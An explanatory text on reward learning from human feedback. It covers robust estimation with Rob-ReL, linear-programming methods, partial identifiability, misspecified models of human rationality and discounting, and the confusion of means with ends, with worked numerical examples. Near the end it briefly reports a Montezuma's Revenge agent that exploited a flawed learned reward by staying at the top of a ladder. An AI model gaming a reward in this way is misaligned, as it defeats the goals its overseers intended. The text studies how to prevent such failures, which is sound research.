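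Rob-ReL received six randomly generated pieces of feedback that were consistent with the target reward: three trajectory comparisons, two policy comparisons and one demonstration. It did not receive the target reward itself. The policy comparisons and the demonstration came from roads with other layouts and starting lanes, but they are still useful because every piece of feedback constrains the same three numbers.

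| | Difference in return, right minus left |
|---|---|
| Target reward | 0.39 |
| Smallest value over the feasible set | −0.62 |
| Largest value over the feasible set | 1.02 |
| Rob-ReL's estimate | 0.20 |
| Minimax error | 0.82 |

The estimate is off by 0.19, but a user who doesn't know the target reward knows only that the error is at most 0.82. If the user chose an arbitrary feasible reward instead, the error could be as large as 1.64. In this example, the average of the two extreme rewards is feasible and also gives the estimate of 0.20.

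So wide an interval means that the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers. Even a user who simply guessed that she was indifferent would be wrong by at most 1.02, not much more than 0.82. If the user has to choose one of the two policies for her, always steering right can cost her 0.62 and always steering left 1.02. Choosing left with probability q makes the two risks equal when

q × 1.02 = (1 − q) × 0.62, which gives q = 0.378

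The largest possible expected regret is then 0.386. A user who can't accept that has to ask Alice for more.

The interval is wide partly because the feedback was lenient. The demonstrator could do up to 1 worse than the best policy, on a road where even five balls in a row would be worth only 3.5. The comparisons also had margins, which appear to limit how much the first option's return can exceed the second's. The margins for the trajectories were 0.3, 1 and −0.5. The last is the strictest, since it requires the second trajectory to be better by at least 0.5.

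### Why the endpoints are easy to find

Rob-ReL relies on the result that the best estimate is the midpoint of the interval, so it only has to find the two endpoints. It looks for the feasible rewards that make

⟨d¹ − d², r⟩

as small and as large as possible, where d¹ and d² are the visit distributions of the two policies.

Both are *convex* problems, in which any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The difference in return is linear in the reward. The constraints from comparisons are linear too. A demonstration with an allowed loss of t gives

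max over π of J^π(r) − J^demo(r) ≤ t

Each J^π is linear in r, so their maximum is convex, which means that its value at the average of two rewards is at most the average of its values at those rewards. If two rewards satisfy the constraint, so does every reward between them.

This property would not hold if the inequality were reversed. Suppose Alice says that the ball's reward is at least 0.2 lower than the best item's. Rewards of (0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2) for the ball, square and triangle both fit, but their average, (0, 0.1, 0.1), does not.

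### Rob-ReL step by step

Rob-ReL starts by estimating the visit distributions from recorded trips. If 68 out of 100 recorded drivers are in the right lane at the second step, the estimate is 0.68. Comparisons require nothing more, since they concern only recorded trips or policies.

Using a demonstration also requires knowledge of the environment, because its constraint compares the demonstrator's policy with every other policy, including ones nobody has tried. For each demonstration, Rob-ReL therefore runs an exploration algorithm called RF-Express, which makes its own trips in the demonstrator's environment to estimate the transition probabilities well enough to plan for any reward.

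The remaining steps are easier to follow in a smaller, invented example. Suppose there is a ball in the right lane and a square in the left, worth b and s to Alice, both between 0 and 1. The question is how large b − s is. She has given two pieces of feedback:

- One driver picks up a ball on half of all trips and nothing on the others, while another picks up a square on every trip. Alice likes the first driver no better than the second, so 0.5b − s ≤ 0.
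- Alice herself always takes the ball and says that this costs her at most 0.2 compared with the better item, so max(b, s) − b − 0.2 ≤ 0.

To find the largest possible lead, Rob-ReL attaches a price to violating each constraint, λ for the first and μ for the second. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

b − s − λ(0.5b − s) − μ(max(b, s) − b − 0.2)

The multipliers λ and μ can't be negative, and the terms in brackets are zero or less for any feasible reward, so the Lagrangian is at least b − s. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, it reduces to 0.5b, which is never more than 0.5. So no feasible reward can give a lead above 0.5, and (1, 0.5) gives a lead of exactly 0.5.

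Rob-ReL finds suitable Lagrange multipliers by trial and error. It starts with all rewards and multipliers at zero and repeats two small steps. It moves the reward in the direction that raises the Lagrangian, keeping every entry between 0 and 1. It also raises the multiplier of each constraint the current reward violates and lowers the others. In the example, b climbs to 1 while s stays at 0, which violates the first constraint, so λ rises. Once λ exceeds 1, raising s increases the Lagrangian. From then on, s and λ oscillate around 0.5 and 1, respectively, and the average of the rewards visited approaches (1, 0.5).

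This is the *primal-dual subgradient method*. A subgradient replaces the ordinary slope where a function has a kink, as max(b, s) does when b = s. In a longer problem, each step of the method also involves finding the best policy for the current reward in each demonstrator's environment. Rob-ReL finds these policies by working backwards from the last time step.

A second run, with the signs reversed, finds the smallest lead, which is −0.2 here because Alice loses at most 0.2 by her own choice. Rob-ReL then returns the interval's midpoint, 0.15, and half its width, 0.35.

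For Alice's road, Lazzati and Metelli ran Rob-ReL for 1,200 iterations with a step size of 0.01, using the exact policies and transition probabilities. They checked the result by comparing the rewards on a grid over the feasible set, which gave similar values.

Rob-ReL can also be used to bound the error of another method's estimate. If that method puts Alice's preference for steering right at 0.5, its error is at most 1.12, the distance from 0.5 to the farther endpoint, −0.62.

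### The guarantee and the strictly feasible reward

Let I be the true minimax error and Î the one Rob-ReL reports. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data and iterations, the following two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

actual error of the estimate ≤ I + ε

|I − Î| ≤ ε

The user sees only Î, so they can conclude that the actual error is at most Î + 2ε. More data reduce ε but not I.

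The proof assumes *Slater's condition*, which means that some reward satisfies every constraint by at least a positive margin ξ. In the small example, the reward (1, 1) satisfies the first constraint by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, so ξ can be 0.2.

The margin matters because the constraints contain estimated quantities. A constraint's multiplier is the rate at which an endpoint moves when the constraint shifts slightly. With λ = 1, loosening the first constraint by 0.01 raises the largest lead by 0.01. If some reward satisfies the constraints with a margin, that limits how large the multipliers can be, and so limits how far estimation errors can move the endpoints.

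Without an allowance for sampling error, a tiny error can make the interval badly wrong. If two policy comparisons together imply that 0.5b = 0.5s, the ball's value can be anything from 0 to 1. But if sampling error turns the constraints into 0.51b ≤ 0.5s and 0.51s ≤ 0.5b, the only reward left is (0, 0), and the ball's value seems to be exactly 0.

Slater's condition also rules out the most common assumption about demonstrators, that they are optimal. An optimal expert has an allowed loss of t = 0, and no policy can lose less than zero, so no reward satisfies that constraint with any margin. In general, ξ can't be larger than the smallest t. Lazzati and Metelli allow t = 0 when they describe the problems Rob-ReL handles, but their theorem doesn't cover it. Someone who believes the expert is optimal would still have to allow a small loss, which widens the interval a little.

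Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of recorded trips needed for each policy is at most

(S · A · H⁵ / (ε²ξ²)) · log(1/δ)

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. For exploration in each demonstrator's environment, S + log(1/δ) replaces log(1/δ). Halving ε or ξ therefore requires four times as many trips, and doubling the length of a trip requires 32 times as many. Doubling the number of states doubles the first bound and, in large problems, roughly quadruples the second.

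These are worst-case bounds, and far fewer trips and iterations may be enough in practice. If ξ were 0.5 on Alice's road, the formulas would require about 207 million recorded trips per policy and 747 million exploratory ones for an accuracy of 0.1 with 99% confidence. The formula for iterations gives about 200 million, but 1,200 were enough in the experiment, which had only three unknown rewards.

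The published version, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, adds simulations. A summary on the website Paper Notes gives the following figures for the errors that Lazzati and Metelli measured in the estimate and in the reported minimax error:

| Problem | Data | Error in the estimate | Error in the minimax error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 50 trips per policy, 100 for exploration | 0.07 | 0.09 |
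| 3 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 500 and 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 states, 10 actions, 15 steps | Small samples | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 100 states, 10 actions, 15 steps | Large samples | 0.04 | 0.06 |

In the small problem, ten times as much data cut both errors to less than a third of their size, roughly as expected if they shrink with the square root of the sample size. The errors in the large problem are bigger, but so are the returns, since a trip has three times as many steps. With small samples, the reported minimax error is the less reliable of the two numbers, which is awkward because users need it to judge whether to trust the estimate.

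### Linear programming with a fixed log

Rob-ReL has to explore each demonstrator's environment. The method in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs only a fixed log of an expert's trajectories, though it can also use comparisons between trajectories.

They avoid the maximum over all policies by introducing one extra unknown v(s) for each state, with

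v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

for every state and action. Any v that satisfies these inequalities is an upper bound on the return that any policy can achieve. If the expert's return reaches this bound at the starting state, the expert is optimal. All these conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard *linear programming* solver can search the feasible set directly. A comparison adds one more linear inequality. Since people sometimes contradict themselves, each condition gets some slack.

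The feasible set always contains the zero reward, which is useless for planning. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the expert's advantage over a poor policy, such as acting at random. Rob-ReL does the same calculation for its upper endpoint when it compares the expert with the random policy. Minimising that advantage would give the lower endpoint, so linear programming can produce an interval too. Their chosen reward gives the upper endpoint, which may be a sensible choice for imitating the expert but is the most optimistic estimate of how much better the expert is.

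However, an interval from their estimated set would not always be safe. Their theorem states that the expert is nearly optimal under every reward in the set, but not that the set contains the target reward. The method also gives a reward of 0 to every action that doesn't appear in the log. If Jonas always goes to the bakery, the café and the canteen would both get a reward of 0, as if he liked them equally, although his choices don't show whether he does.

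Unseen actions also limit the theorem. Its parameter B determines how far other policies may depart from what the expert does. If the expert never tries some actions, no value of B can cover every policy, although Kim and colleagues say that a large enough one does. Given enough data, a reward of −1 for the bakery and 0 for everything else passes their test, even though Jonas would be better off eating anywhere else under that reward.

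For the policies the theorem does cover, one part of the error shrinks in proportion to √(SA/N) as the number of trajectories N grows. Another part, (1 + B)γ^H, does not shrink with N, because the recorded trajectories end after H steps. With the values from the paper's simulations, γ = 0.95 and H = 20, this second part is at least 0.72, and the largest possible loss is 2, so the guarantee is weak unless the trajectories are long.

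Those simulations had 10 states and 2 actions, with true rewards of 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other. The linear programs generally came closer to the optimal behaviour than a method that fits a softmax expert. Adding comparisons helped, especially when the labeller also indicated how much better one trajectory was. A strict gap of this kind rules out the zero reward, as the margin of −0.5 does in Alice's case.

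### What Rob-ReL cannot do

Rob-ReL estimates how much better one given policy is than another. Lazzati and Metelli show that it also works for two trajectories, and for some other kinds of feedback that keep the problem convex. For instance, the feedback can be that a demonstration is almost as bad as possible, or that one policy is worth at least 80% of another.

Finding the best policy for an uncertain reward is harder than comparing two policies. To choose between always steering left and always steering right, Alice needs only the interval's two endpoints. But if she can use any policy, she has to compute worst-case regrets, and the search for them can get stuck at a local maximum. Rob-ReL avoids this problem because it only minimises or maximises a linear function.

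Rob-ReL stores a separate number for every combination of state, action and step. The larger of the two simulated problems has 15,000 of these combinations, and a car with cameras would have far too many to list. The feedback in the road experiment was computer-generated and always consistent with the target reward, so the experiment shows that the calculation works but doesn't measure how wide the intervals would be with real drivers.

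### Choosing what to ask next

Lazzati and Metelli's rule for choosing further feedback is to take the question whose least helpful reply still reduces the minimax error the most. In the small example with the ball and the square, the lead b − s lies between −0.2 and 0.5, and the minimax error is 0.35. One could ask Alice any of these questions:

| Question | Interval after her reply | Guaranteed reduction in minimax error |
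|---|---|---|
| Do you prefer one ball or one square? | 0 to 0.5, or −0.2 to 0 | 0.10 |
| Do you prefer two balls or one square? | −0.2 to 0.5, or −0.2 to 0 | 0 |
| How often would you choose a ball over a square? | A single value | 0.35 |

The last row assumes that Alice follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1 and answers often enough to reveal the exact rate.

If Alice prefers two balls to one square, her reply shrinks the feasible set but not the interval, as Mira's first remark about lunch did. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set, but it doesn't guarantee a narrower interval, because the demonstrator may rule out only rewards that lie away from the interval's two ends.

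Checking the extreme rewards is a quick way to rule out questions that may not narrow the interval. The largest lead, 0.5, occurs at (1, 0.5), and the smallest, −0.2, occurs at (0.5, 0.7), among others. Under both of these rewards, Alice prefers two balls to one square. If she says so, both remain feasible and the interval doesn't change. A question is guaranteed to narrow the interval only if the rewards at one end lead to a different reply from those at the other.

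Each question that passes this check requires computing both endpoints for every possible reply. With 100 candidate comparisons and two replies to each, that makes 400 endpoint problems. If the next piece of feedback is a demonstration, the reply could be any policy, so going through them all is impossible. Lazzati and Metelli also define the rule for this case but don't give an algorithm for it.

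## When the assumption about the person is wrong

An error interval is guaranteed to contain the true error only if the target reward satisfies every constraint. Mira ranked the bakery first, the café second and the canteen last, which puts the bakery's lead over the canteen, r₁ − r₃, between 0 and 1. But suppose she gave the ranking she thought her friend wanted to hear, and her actual rewards are (0.5, 0.6, 0.7). The bakery's lead is then −0.2, which is outside the interval. The friend estimates the lead as 0.5 and believes this is off by at most 0.5, but it is off by 0.7. The friend also books the bakery, expecting no regret, but the regret is 0.2 because Mira would have received 0.7 at the canteen.

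A false constraint does not always make the interval wrong. If Mira's rewards were (0.9, 0.95, 0.5), her ranking would be wrong about the bakery and the café, but the bakery's lead over the canteen would be 0.4, which is still inside the interval. The friend would be right by luck, because her calculation does not guarantee this result.

### Allowing for mistakes

The friend can protect herself by giving each constraint some *slack*. If each of Mira's two comparisons may be wrong by up to t, then

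r₁ ≥ r₂ − t and r₂ ≥ r₃ − t, so r₁ − r₃ ≥ −2t

The reward (0, t, 2t) reaches this lower end for any t up to 0.5, and the upper end is still 1. The best estimate is therefore 0.5 − t, and the minimax error is 0.5 + t.

| Slack t | Interval for r₁ − r₃ | Best estimate | Minimax error | Actual error if r₁ − r₃ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | −0.1 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
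| 0.1 | −0.2 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A slack of 0.1 is just enough to include the true reward function. It also makes the friend's booking less certain, because the bakery can now leave Mira up to 0.2 worse off. The slack adds up in longer rankings. With ten places in a row and a slack of t, the lower bound on the first place's lead over the last would be −9t. At a slack of 0.1, the first place could therefore be worth 0.9 less than the last, and the ranking would rule out almost nothing.

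The friend cannot determine the right value of t from the feedback alone. Ratliff and colleagues, who introduced slack into inverse reinforcement learning in 2006, set it using the data. Their method looks for rewards under which no policy beats the demonstrator by much. Mira's ranking is perfectly consistent, so some reward fits it with zero slack. The smallest slack that lets some reward fit measures how inconsistent the feedback is, so it can be zero even when the feedback is false.

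Lazzati and Metelli discuss this choice as a problem of model selection, using the example of a driver who wants to demonstrate safe driving. An observer can assume that the driver is optimal, that he follows the softmax rule, or only that his return is within some ε of the best. Every reward that fits the first assumption also fits the third, so assuming optimality can only lower the minimax error or leave it unchanged. But it increases the error from misspecification, which nobody can measure. The friend, for instance, can compute the first four columns of the table but not the last.

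If the minimax error is too large and no more feedback is available, Lazzati and Metelli accept a stricter assumption, as long as it still seems realistic. If no realistic assumption reduces the error enough, they conclude that the data cannot support the application. They allow the assumption to be inexact as long as the final result is acceptable.

### Values and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can learn what a person wants in the extreme case where the observer knows everything she would do but nothing about how well she pursues her goals. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018.

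They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. When Jonas always goes to the bakery, at least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Rewards for bakery, café and canteen |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best place | (1, 0, 0) |
| Chooses the worst place | (−1, 0, 0) |
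| Goes to the bakery whatever the rewards are | (0, 0, 0), or any others |

The last row gives the result that every reward fits every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the result has a serious consequence. They apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted rewards, which says that whatever policy the observer chooses, some reward gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Someone who books lunch for Jonas without any assumption about his planner is no better off than Mira's friend was before she had any feedback, when the minimax regret was 0.667 out of 1.

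More environments do not help. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

in every environment. Amin and Singh's experiments with lotteries identify the reward of an optimal expert, but someone who always chose what she liked least would lead them to the exact opposite of her reward.

In the example of Jonas's noisy choices, he picks the bakery 50% of the time, the café 30% and the canteen 20%. If the noise level σ is unknown but positive, the bakery's lead over the café is above 0 and at most 0.557. If σ may also be negative, Jonas might tend to choose what he likes less, and the lead could be anything from −0.557 to 0.557. When the bakery closes, the observer then no longer knows whether the café or the canteen is the better substitute. The safest choice is a coin toss between the two, with an expected regret of up to 0.221.

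### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Let K stand for this length. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) that fits can produce the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a few more lines of code. So for every pair that fits,

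K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − a small constant

Conversely, one can build the odd pairs in Jonas's table from the policy with a few lines of code. For the last pair, the program stores π, ignores the reward and sets the reward to zero. So for these pairs,

K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of a person has to be longer, because it must describe both what she does and which of her actions are mistakes, which the policy alone does not reveal. Even if an observer ruled out the shortest pairs, simplicity would barely favor the reasonable pair (p, R) over (−p, −R), which adds only two minus signs.

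The argument is not a complete proof, because complexity depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the character "0" could stand for the true planner and reward, which would make them the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann state their results for "reasonable" languages and admit that the term has no settled definition.

One reply is to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower, which would give the planner a principled form. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it would also require people's goals to be roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

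Another approach is to learn the planner where the reward is already known. If Jonas takes €20 rather than €10 whenever he can, he does not seem to be someone who picks what he likes least. But the observer has assumed that Jonas would rather have more money and that he chooses lunch in the same way, and the choices themselves support neither assumption. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

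Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning a person's values requires *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless. They compare the need for these assumptions with David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They also note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some normative assumptions.

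These assumptions can be quite weak. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an observer who wrongly assumes a person is Boltzmann-rational still infers a reward with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An assumption of this sort is enough to rule out the possibility that Jonas prefers what he avoids.

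The condition is also necessary, and even a standard model can violate it. Suppose the park gate is always open and two equally good paths start behind it. The park is worth 0.2 to Mira and the road 0.5. If she is entropy-maximising with a noise level of 1, she rates the park at 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.89 and goes there on 59.7% of mornings. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will infer that the park is worth 0.39 more to her than the road, when it is worth 0.3 less.

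### A distance between rewards

Measuring how wrong an inferred reward is requires a distance, but the straight-line distance between two lists of rewards can mislead. Doubling every reward can produce a list that is far from the original but ranks policies in the same order. The lists (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) are close together but lead to opposite choices.

Skalse and Abate use *STARC distances*, short for standardised reward comparison. The version they use most has three steps:

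1. From all rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by redistribution between the possible results of an action, take the one with the smallest straight-line length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

For Mira's three lunches, the first step amounts to subtracting the average, so (1, 0.5, 0) becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5). The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways.

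| First reward | Second reward | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | 0 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.26 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) | 1 |

A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two directions, and a right angle to 0.71.

Skalse and Abate prove upper and lower bounds on regret in terms of the distance. If someone switches policies because the inferred reward favours the new one, the loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such switch, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. Any other distance with both properties differs from this one by at most constant factors.

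The loss is relative, unlike the regret in Lazzati and Metelli's framework. In the table's last row, Mira's actual reward is as far as possible from (1, 0.5, 0). Booking the bakery gives her only 0.2 less reward than her best lunch would, but that is the whole difference between her best and worst lunch.

Skalse and Abate use the same distance to measure ambiguity. For each group of rewards that the data cannot separate, they find the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two rewards in the group. The largest diameter across all groups, the *upper diameter*, measures the ambiguity left by the least informative behaviour an observer might see, and the smallest, the *lower diameter*, measures the ambiguity left by the most informative.

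For both kinds of softmax expert, the upper and lower diameters are 0 in an unchanged environment. For an optimal expert who takes every best action, the lower diameter is 0, since an expert who takes every available action reveals that all policies are equally good. The upper diameter is above 0 in all but the smallest problems. With three lunches, it is 0.87. If Jonas always goes to the bakery, his rewards could be almost (1, 1, 0) or almost (1, 0, 1).

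If the reward will be used under different transition probabilities or a different discount factor, both diameters rise to 1. Changing the discount factor has this effect only if actions affect what happens next. Since even the lower diameter is 1, no behaviour is informative enough to prevent this.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong discount factors

The same fact makes false beliefs about the environment dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if an observer has the transition probabilities or the discount factor even slightly wrong, no guarantee below a distance of 0.5 is possible. This holds for optimal experts, both kinds of softmax expert, and almost any other model in which the person maximises discounted reward.

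The 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose Mira's park gate is open on 80% of mornings, but her friend believes it is open on 90%. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour at 80%, the friend infers the same reward in both cases. If that inferred reward is within ε of both, the two original rewards can be at most 2ε apart. But rewards that lead to the same behaviour at 80% can be a distance of 1 apart when measured at 90%, so ε is at least 0.5. When distance is measured at 80%, the error arises because the friend's model cannot separate rewards that are a distance of 1 apart in the real environment.

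Whether this matters in practice depends on which rewards the friend admits. Mira heads for the park on 57.9% of mornings, so its lead is 0.32. If only the two rides matter, the friend will calculate

0.9 × (p − q) = 0.32, which gives p − q = 0.356

instead of 0.4, a harmless mistake. But suppose that the reward may also depend on whether Mira finds the gate open. A bonus of 0.6 for an open gate and a penalty of 5.4 for a shut one cancel out at 90%, so the friend's method might return a reward that contains both. In the real environment they lower the park's lead by 0.6, from 0.284 to −0.316, and the road seems better.

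Limits on the rewards reduce the effect of a wrong assumption. If everything that follows from Mira's choice is worth between 0 and 1 in total, the rewards that fit the friend's false belief put the park's real lead between 0.22 and 0.396, a range that contains the true value. A mistake of ten percentage points could still reverse the order of two routes that differ by less than 0.1. The STARC distance would then be 1, but the regret would be below 0.1.

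If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, potential shaping that makes no difference under that assumption can change which policy is best under the correct one, as the bonus and penalty did after the swap of the tram and the ferry. If the observer assumes 0.95 and the correct value is 0.94, a potential of 50 in one state changes the return from going there first by 50 × (0.95 − 0.94) = 0.5. A large enough potential can change which policy is best however small the difference between the discount factors. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to get the factor exactly right.

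A wrong noise level, by contrast, only rescales the reward, so it causes no error by this measure. If Jonas's noise level is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred rewards have a distance of 0 from the true ones. But the observer will overestimate the difference in reward between the bakery and the café by a factor of two (0.511 instead of 0.256), which matters to anyone who wants to know how much farther Jonas would walk to the bakery.

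Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model can guarantee any distance below 1 when the observed policy may be slightly off. A softmax expert chooses the bakery 50.25% of the time if it leads the café by 0.01, and 49.75% if it trails by 0.01, so a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred order. The proof uses people who care very little about any of their options, and Skalse and Abate concede that such people may be rare. Requiring rewards to have a certain length doesn't exclude them, because rewards of that length may still consist almost entirely of potential shaping.

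They see their results as a serious challenge to using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want. That seems right for guarantees that must cover every conceivable reward. They suggest addressing this by restricting the set of rewards, provided it still contains the true one, but that condition brings back the trade-off over slack. In experiments from 2021, Chan and colleagues found that false models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduced these errors.

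### People who discount differently

All these models use exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, for instance by a factor of 1/(1 + t) for a delay of t steps, so early steps of delay reduce the value much more than later ones.

Suppose Jonas can have a coffee now, worth 1, or a coffee with cake an hour later, worth 1.5. He discounts the second to 1.5/2 = 0.75, so with a noise level of 1 he takes the coffee 56.2% of the time. An observer who assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 concludes that

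coffee − 0.9 × cake = 0.25

If rewards lie between 0 and 2, the observer infers that the coffee's lead over the coffee with cake is between 0.056 and 0.25. The true lead is −0.5, so the observer has mistaken impatience for a dislike of cake.

Skalse and Abate's theorem about wrong discount factors does not carry over directly to hyperbolic discounting. The theorem requires that potential shaping leave behaviour unchanged, which depends on the intermediate potentials cancelling. They cancel only if the weight on each step is γ times the weight on the step before, which is not true of hyperbolic discounting. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* leaves open whether a similar theorem holds in that case.

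Even a correct model of Jonas's discounting would leave a problem, because the discounting also makes him change his mind. Ten hours ahead, he values the coffee at 1/11 ≈ 0.091 and the coffee with cake at 1.5/12 = 0.125, so he would rather wait for the cake. When the time comes, he tends to take the coffee alone. Someone who plans for him has to decide which choice is the mistake, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

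### Means and ends

People also choose things for what they lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables only for her health.

A learner can infer the wrong reward if it assumes that a person judges a fragment of a trajectory only by the rewards in it, when she also counts V*, the value of the state where it ends. V* measures how much more reward than average she can expect from that state if she acts optimally. If the fragments are single steps from the same state, the learner attributes the whole difference in her judgments to the rewards of the states they reach. The inferred reward is then V* plus a constant, so the learner treats states that are only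 useful for getting reward later as rewarding in themselves.

With longer fragments, the result is some mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion β by

inferred reward = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

up to scale and an added constant. They then show in an example with three states that even a small β can be disastrous:

- In the common state, worth 0, the agent can stay or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε.
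- In the instrumental state, worth −1, it can stay or move on to the goal.
- At the goal, worth a large amount M, it returns to the common state.

The measure of success is the average reward per step. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends most of its time waiting in the common state and averages

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.97

The worst it can do is to enter the instrumental state and stay there, for an average of −1.

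The instrumental state has a high value because the goal is only one step away. Its V* exceeds that of the common state by (M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) ≈ 97. With β = 0.1, its inferred reward is therefore

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 97.06 ≈ 8.8

relative to the common state. By staying there, the agent collects 8.8 at every step, while moving on brings an average inferred reward of only about 1.1. So the agent that maximises the inferred reward follows the worst policy there is.

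The threshold for β here is about 0.02. In general it is roughly 1/M + ε, so any degree of confusion, however slight, makes the worst policy look best if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Marklund and colleagues prove this, and also that M does not have to be large if the learner mistakes V* entirely for the reward. With ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is then enough.

Potential shaping also adds values to rewards, but it does no harm because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. With that subtraction, staying in the instrumental state would gain and lose 97 at each step, leaving only the −1.

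Allowing for errors in the feedback would not solve the learner's problem. Comparisons between the instrumental state and the goal imply that the goal is better by about 2, but it is actually better by 101. The learner would have to allow each comparison to be wrong by 99 to keep the true reward among its candidates, which would make the feedback nearly useless.

Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key it needed to complete the level. The learned reward model would reward the agent indefinitely for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever good outcomes are hard to repeat and promising but unrewarding situations are easy to stay in. But their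 theorem covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that real reward models are exact mixtures of reward and value.

### When the data reveal the mistake

An empty feasible set proves that at least one assumption is false. How easily the set becomes empty depends on the feedback. Suppose Mira says that she likes the bakery at least as much as the café, the café at least as much as the canteen, and the canteen at least as much as the bakery. Her answers fit any reward under which she likes all three equally. Choice rates can empty the set more easily. If she chooses the bakery over the café 60% of the time and the café over the canteen 55% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model she should choose the bakery over the canteen 64.7% of the time. If the long-run rate is instead 50%, no reward fits.

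Jonas's impatience would show up in the same way. If the observer also offers him the coffee in ten hours or the coffee with cake in eleven, he will choose the coffee alone only 49.1% of the time. With exponential discounting, adding the same delay to both options cannot reverse a preference, so no combination of rewards and discount factor fits both rates. Questions about waiting can also reveal the confusion of means and ends, which comparisons of single steps cannot detect. The person in the three-state example values an extra step in the common state at 0 and one in the instrumental state at −1. The rewards of the two states therefore differ by −1, whereas the single-step comparisons implied a difference of 97.

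Demonstrations in a single environment may never reveal that the model of the person is false. If the model assumes the person is optimal, a constant reward fits any behavior. Skalse and Abate point out that the Boltzmann-rational model also fits any policy that takes every action with positive probability, because some reward produces exactly those probabilities. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer can choose 40 reward values to match only 30 independent probabilities. An action that the person never takes would contradict the model, but most algorithms would treat it as very rare.

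Limits on the rewards can leave no reward that fits the observed behavior, and so can adding a second environment. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, two environments give the observer 60 probabilities to explain. If the two environments together identify the reward up to a constant, the reward has only 39 free numbers to account for them, so most pairs of policies fit no reward. But if the planner can be anything, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, every reward fits, however many environments the observer sees.

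An empty set also does not show which assumption is false. Mira's ranking alone gave her friend no reason for doubt. If the friend now watches her choose between the bakery and the canteen, she will go to the canteen 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this puts the canteen ahead by 0.2, which contradicts her ranking. The friend still has to decide whether to trust her ranking or her choices.
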